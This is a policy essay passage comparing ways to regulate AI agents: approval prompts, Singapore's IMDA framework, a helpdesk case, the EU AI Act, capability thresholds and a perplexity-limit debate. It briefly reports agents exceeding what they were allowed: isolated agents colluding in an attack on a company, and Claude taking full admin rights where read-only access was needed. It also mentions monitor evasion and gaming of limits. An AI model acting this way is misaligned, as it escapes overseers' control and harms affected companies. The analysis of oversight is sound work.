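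### Which approvals are worth having

These results support Anthropic's advice against requiring approval of every action, and two of the three experiments were independent of the company. They don't show that a regulator should require no approvals. According to Anthropic, the same users who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents. Developers see plans less often than commands, and they have opinions about what the plans propose. Some rejections must reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but people are at least reading the plans.

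A rule could therefore require approval for only a few serious actions. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls through its API were irreversible. If that rate held for an agent that takes 200 actions a day, a developer who approved only irreversible actions would see one or two prompts a day. But someone or something has to recognise those actions first, and Hossain and colleagues' invoice file shows that the danger may not be visible in the action itself.

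Even a careful reviewer may be following the agent's ideas rather than their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with a coding agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. Most later considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic researchers also took part in this study, though its result is unfavourable to the product. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a regulator who requires a human decision presumably wants the human to influence the outcome, and in this study the coin flips influenced it more than the analysts did.

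### Many agents at once

Supervision is also limited by time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculated that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. By August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but any company that runs agents in parallel will face the same shortage of time to review their work. Agents can also act too quickly for a supervisor to intervene. Rødseth and Wennersberg's criterion for ships requires a warning early enough for even the slowest human response, but a command that deletes a folder gives no warning.

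An agent's autonomy level also leaves out what agents might do together. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A regulator could have known the correct level for each agent without knowing that they might act as a group.

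## Rules for agents that do not rest on levels

IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, covers groups of agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's official guidance for companies that use agents. It warns that agents working together can behave in ways that nobody would predict from testing each one alone, and recommends testing them together and limiting the memory they share. For single agents, too, the framework focuses mainly on what an agent can access and what it can damage, and treats autonomy as one consideration among many.

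Other alternatives to levels have drawbacks. Approving functions one at a time, as the IMO does, takes a lot of evidence. Legal roles like Britain's require a regulator that authorises products. A profile with several scores, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, lacks the short label that a level provides.

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026, according to the ministry announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

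### How Singapore assesses an agent

IMDA asks companies to consider how likely an agent is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It lists five factors for each:

| How bad the harm would be | How likely it is |
|---|---|
| The field of work and its tolerance for error | The agent's autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | The complexity of the task |
| Access to outside systems | Exposure to outside systems |
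| What the agent can change, and how many kinds of action it can take | Reliance on an agent that another company supplies or runs |
| Whether anyone can reverse its actions | The complexity of the whole system |

Autonomy appears only on the right, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Outside systems appear on both sides, because an agent that can send data out may leak it, and one that reads the open web is exposed to prompt injection.

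This list covers what the agent can change and whether anyone can reverse those changes. Unlike several of the level schemes, it therefore distinguishes the coding agent in a sealed environment from the same agent with live credentials.

The drawback is that IMDA gives no weights or scoring rule, so two companies could agree about all ten factors and still disagree about whether to use the agent. Each company also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

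### Limits before approvals

Once a company has chosen a use for an agent, IMDA wants it to limit the agent's tools and data to the minimum the task needs. IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces over limits that rely on the agent following instructions. For example, setting up the system so that the agent cannot call a tool is stronger than telling the agent not to use it. A company can also limit the agent's autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure.

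Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. When Claude chose full administrative control for a job that needed read-only access to billing records, the second rule would have allowed it if the person who asked was an administrator. Restricting the agent to the access the task needed would have prevented it.

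Such limits can be strict, as in IMDA's example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so a malicious prompt cannot extract them from the agent. A shop could similarly cap the total its refund agent may pay out, so that a wrong decision overnight would cost no more than the cap. This approach suits jobs with predictable amounts and recipients, but would be much harder to set up for a general-purpose assistant.

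### Where IMDA puts the human

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends requiring approval at chosen points instead:

- high-stakes steps, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law
- irreversible steps, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
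- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. For high-risk actions, a company can require the reviewer to give written reasons, which at least makes it harder to approve an action without thinking.

Requests should be short and make the risk clear. These aims can conflict, since the more effective prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took longer to read.

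IMDA also wants companies to check whether the approvals work by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate, like the one for Claude Code's permission prompts, may mean that people approve everything automatically or that the agent rarely does anything wrong. Companies could distinguish the two much better by occasionally planting requests that people should reject, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

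CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, bases approval on the type of action. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. This seems the wrong way round, because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands, which need fresh approval even if the user has already allowed similar ones. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on the monitor, and IMDA doesn't report how many bad commands the monitor catches.

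### An IT helpdesk in three tiers

Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before switching it on, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
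|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Proposes a solution, adjusts it and closes the ticket | The person who asked confirms it; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | An engineer approves the fix before it runs |
| 3 | 10% | Live deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Engineers do the work |

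Of every 1,000 tickets, then, engineers would handle 100 themselves and review the agent's work on 300 before it took effect. The other 600 would involve no engineer.

Dayos judged the risk of each kind of work before deciding how much autonomy to allow. That order matters more than the number of tiers, because it ensures that a dangerous task gets scrutiny even if it looks simple. The same agent can also change tiers from one ticket to the next, which would be impossible if the product had a single level.

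The tiers still depend on judgement. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor asks for one, resetting the password again will not recover whatever the impostor has copied. The person who confirms the solution in Tier 1 is also the person who asked, so confirmation does not protect against an impostor. An "access request" in Tier 1 could also be hard to tell apart from a "permission modification" in Tier 3. If the agent misreads a ticket, it might give itself more freedom than Dayos intended.

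Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The published case doesn't report how many tickets the agent got wrong, or whether the old system did better. The framework's case studies report savings of money and time, but no measured reduction in accidents. Its practices are plausible and carefully collected, but there is no evidence yet that companies that follow them have fewer accidents than companies that don't.

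### The levels in Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework describes four degrees of human involvement, from a human who approves every action to one who only observes. It cites Feng and colleagues' five-level scale but leaves out their "consultant", the user whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. The four degrees are meant to help a company describe how it uses an agent, and no duty depends on which one applies.

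The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top may need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, before it enables the higher levels. The levels take account of permissions and data as well as human oversight, so they are closer to risk classes than to autonomy levels. The scale gives a company with 75,000 employees a practical way to decide which projects need a closer look.

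Singapore's approach keeps levels as terms for describing agents and lets companies use them for triage. The levels are less useful to outsiders, because MSD's level 3 means nothing at Dayos and a customer cannot look up either company's definitions.

### Duties by use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not list any levels. The phrase helps determine which software counts as AI, and it requires little autonomy. In its 2025 guidelines on the definition, the European Commission explained that a system has some independence even if a person has to type in the inputs, as long as it generates the output by itself.

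Most of the heavier duties depend on what people use the system for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it only advises a recruiter. A coding agent that works all night with access to a shop's customer database normally is not high-risk, because ordinary programming is not among the listed uses. The Act is right to cover ranking software, since a recruiter might simply accept a biased ranking. But a list of uses, like an autonomy level, does not account for what a system has permission to do, so other laws have to apply if the coding agent deletes the database.

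Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

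The Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree, since oversight has to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It doesn't prescribe approval prompts for every high-risk system, so a provider could choose prompts, monitoring or something else.

Much of Article 14 is about what the overseer is able to do. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they approved 86% of them. A regulator could insist that such oversight isn't "effective", and that would be the better reading of the article, but a provider with clear prompts and a stop button could argue that it has complied.

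The Act has no separate category for agents, which makes general-purpose agents awkward to regulate. If a small firm takes an agent sold for office work and uses it to screen job applicants, the firm may take on the duties of a provider, including technical documentation and risk management. The firm chose the dangerous use, but it probably can't inspect the model.

The Act also sets duties for the developers of the underlying models, based on what the models can do. A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria that include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it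 can use.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 and most other high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. That postponement determines whether Article 14 binds the provider of a recruitment agent at the end of 2026. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm.

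### How a capability threshold works

AI developers use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers generally decide in advance which capabilities would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

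The developer then tests for that capability, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 30% with it. The developer must decide whether a rise of 20 percentage points crosses the threshold. If it does, the model needs stronger safeguards, such as better filters against dangerous requests and tighter security against theft.

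The result doesn't depend on autonomy, so a chatbot that only answers questions could cross this threshold, although it would be at the bottom of any scale of agent autonomy. The safeguards also don't rely on users reading prompts carefully, which is a considerable advantage.

A developer can also strengthen safeguards before it is sure they are needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. This resembles EASA's rule that an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level, except that EASA is a regulator and Anthropic was applying its own policy to its own product. Under such policies the developer writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards, so outsiders have to trust it at every stage. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,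 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluator METR in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a simpler measure, perplexity, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word or word fragment, the model gives a probability to the one that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the loss is the average of their negative logarithms, and perplexity is the same information in another form:

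loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too dismissive, since a limit that eventually rises can still delay a dangerous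 model, though the delay depends on who decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when it practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 scored 137 to o3's 149, but its lower loss made it look more advanced, so a loss limit would have stopped it first.

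Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Kaplan also replied that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

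Even honestly reported figures would be hard to compare. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A common test set would solve this problem, but developers would need to keep it out of their training data.

Perplexity may still be a better metric than computing power. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but prefers it because much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Such efficiency gains would also be a problem for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, because a developer could stay below it and still build a more capable model than last year's.

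Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would catch o3, but somebody has to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results. Neither company is neutral, since a shared limit could slow down its own models or its competitor's.

### Does a capability scale repeat the faults of an autonomy scale?

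A limit based on one number has some of the same problems as autonomy levels. Companies can design around any threshold, and a developer that inflated its loss figure would be acting much like a carmaker that keeps a feature at Level 2. Such a limit can also lead people to treat everything below it as safe, as they did with low levels of driving automation.

A capability scale also doesn't account for permissions. The coding agent in the sealed environment and the one with live credentials run on the same model, so they have the same perplexity and the same capability grade. A threshold can trigger a requirement for a developer to strengthen its safeguards, but it can't determine how much a shop's refund agent should be able to spend or who pays if the agent spends too much.

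Grading a model by its capabilities has two advantages over autonomy levels. An outside tester can, at least in principle, find out what a model can do, whereas SAE's levels depend on what the manufacturer intends. The grade also stays the same when a user switches off approval prompts, although new tools or further training can change it.

Outside testers need access, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, one of the measures Kaplan wants to track. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

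Some of the information may become public anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures for how much of its research AI carries out, how well people and systems oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are more useful to a regulator than a perplexity score, but the company reports them itself, and a member of the public choosing between two agents would learn very little from the figures or the score.
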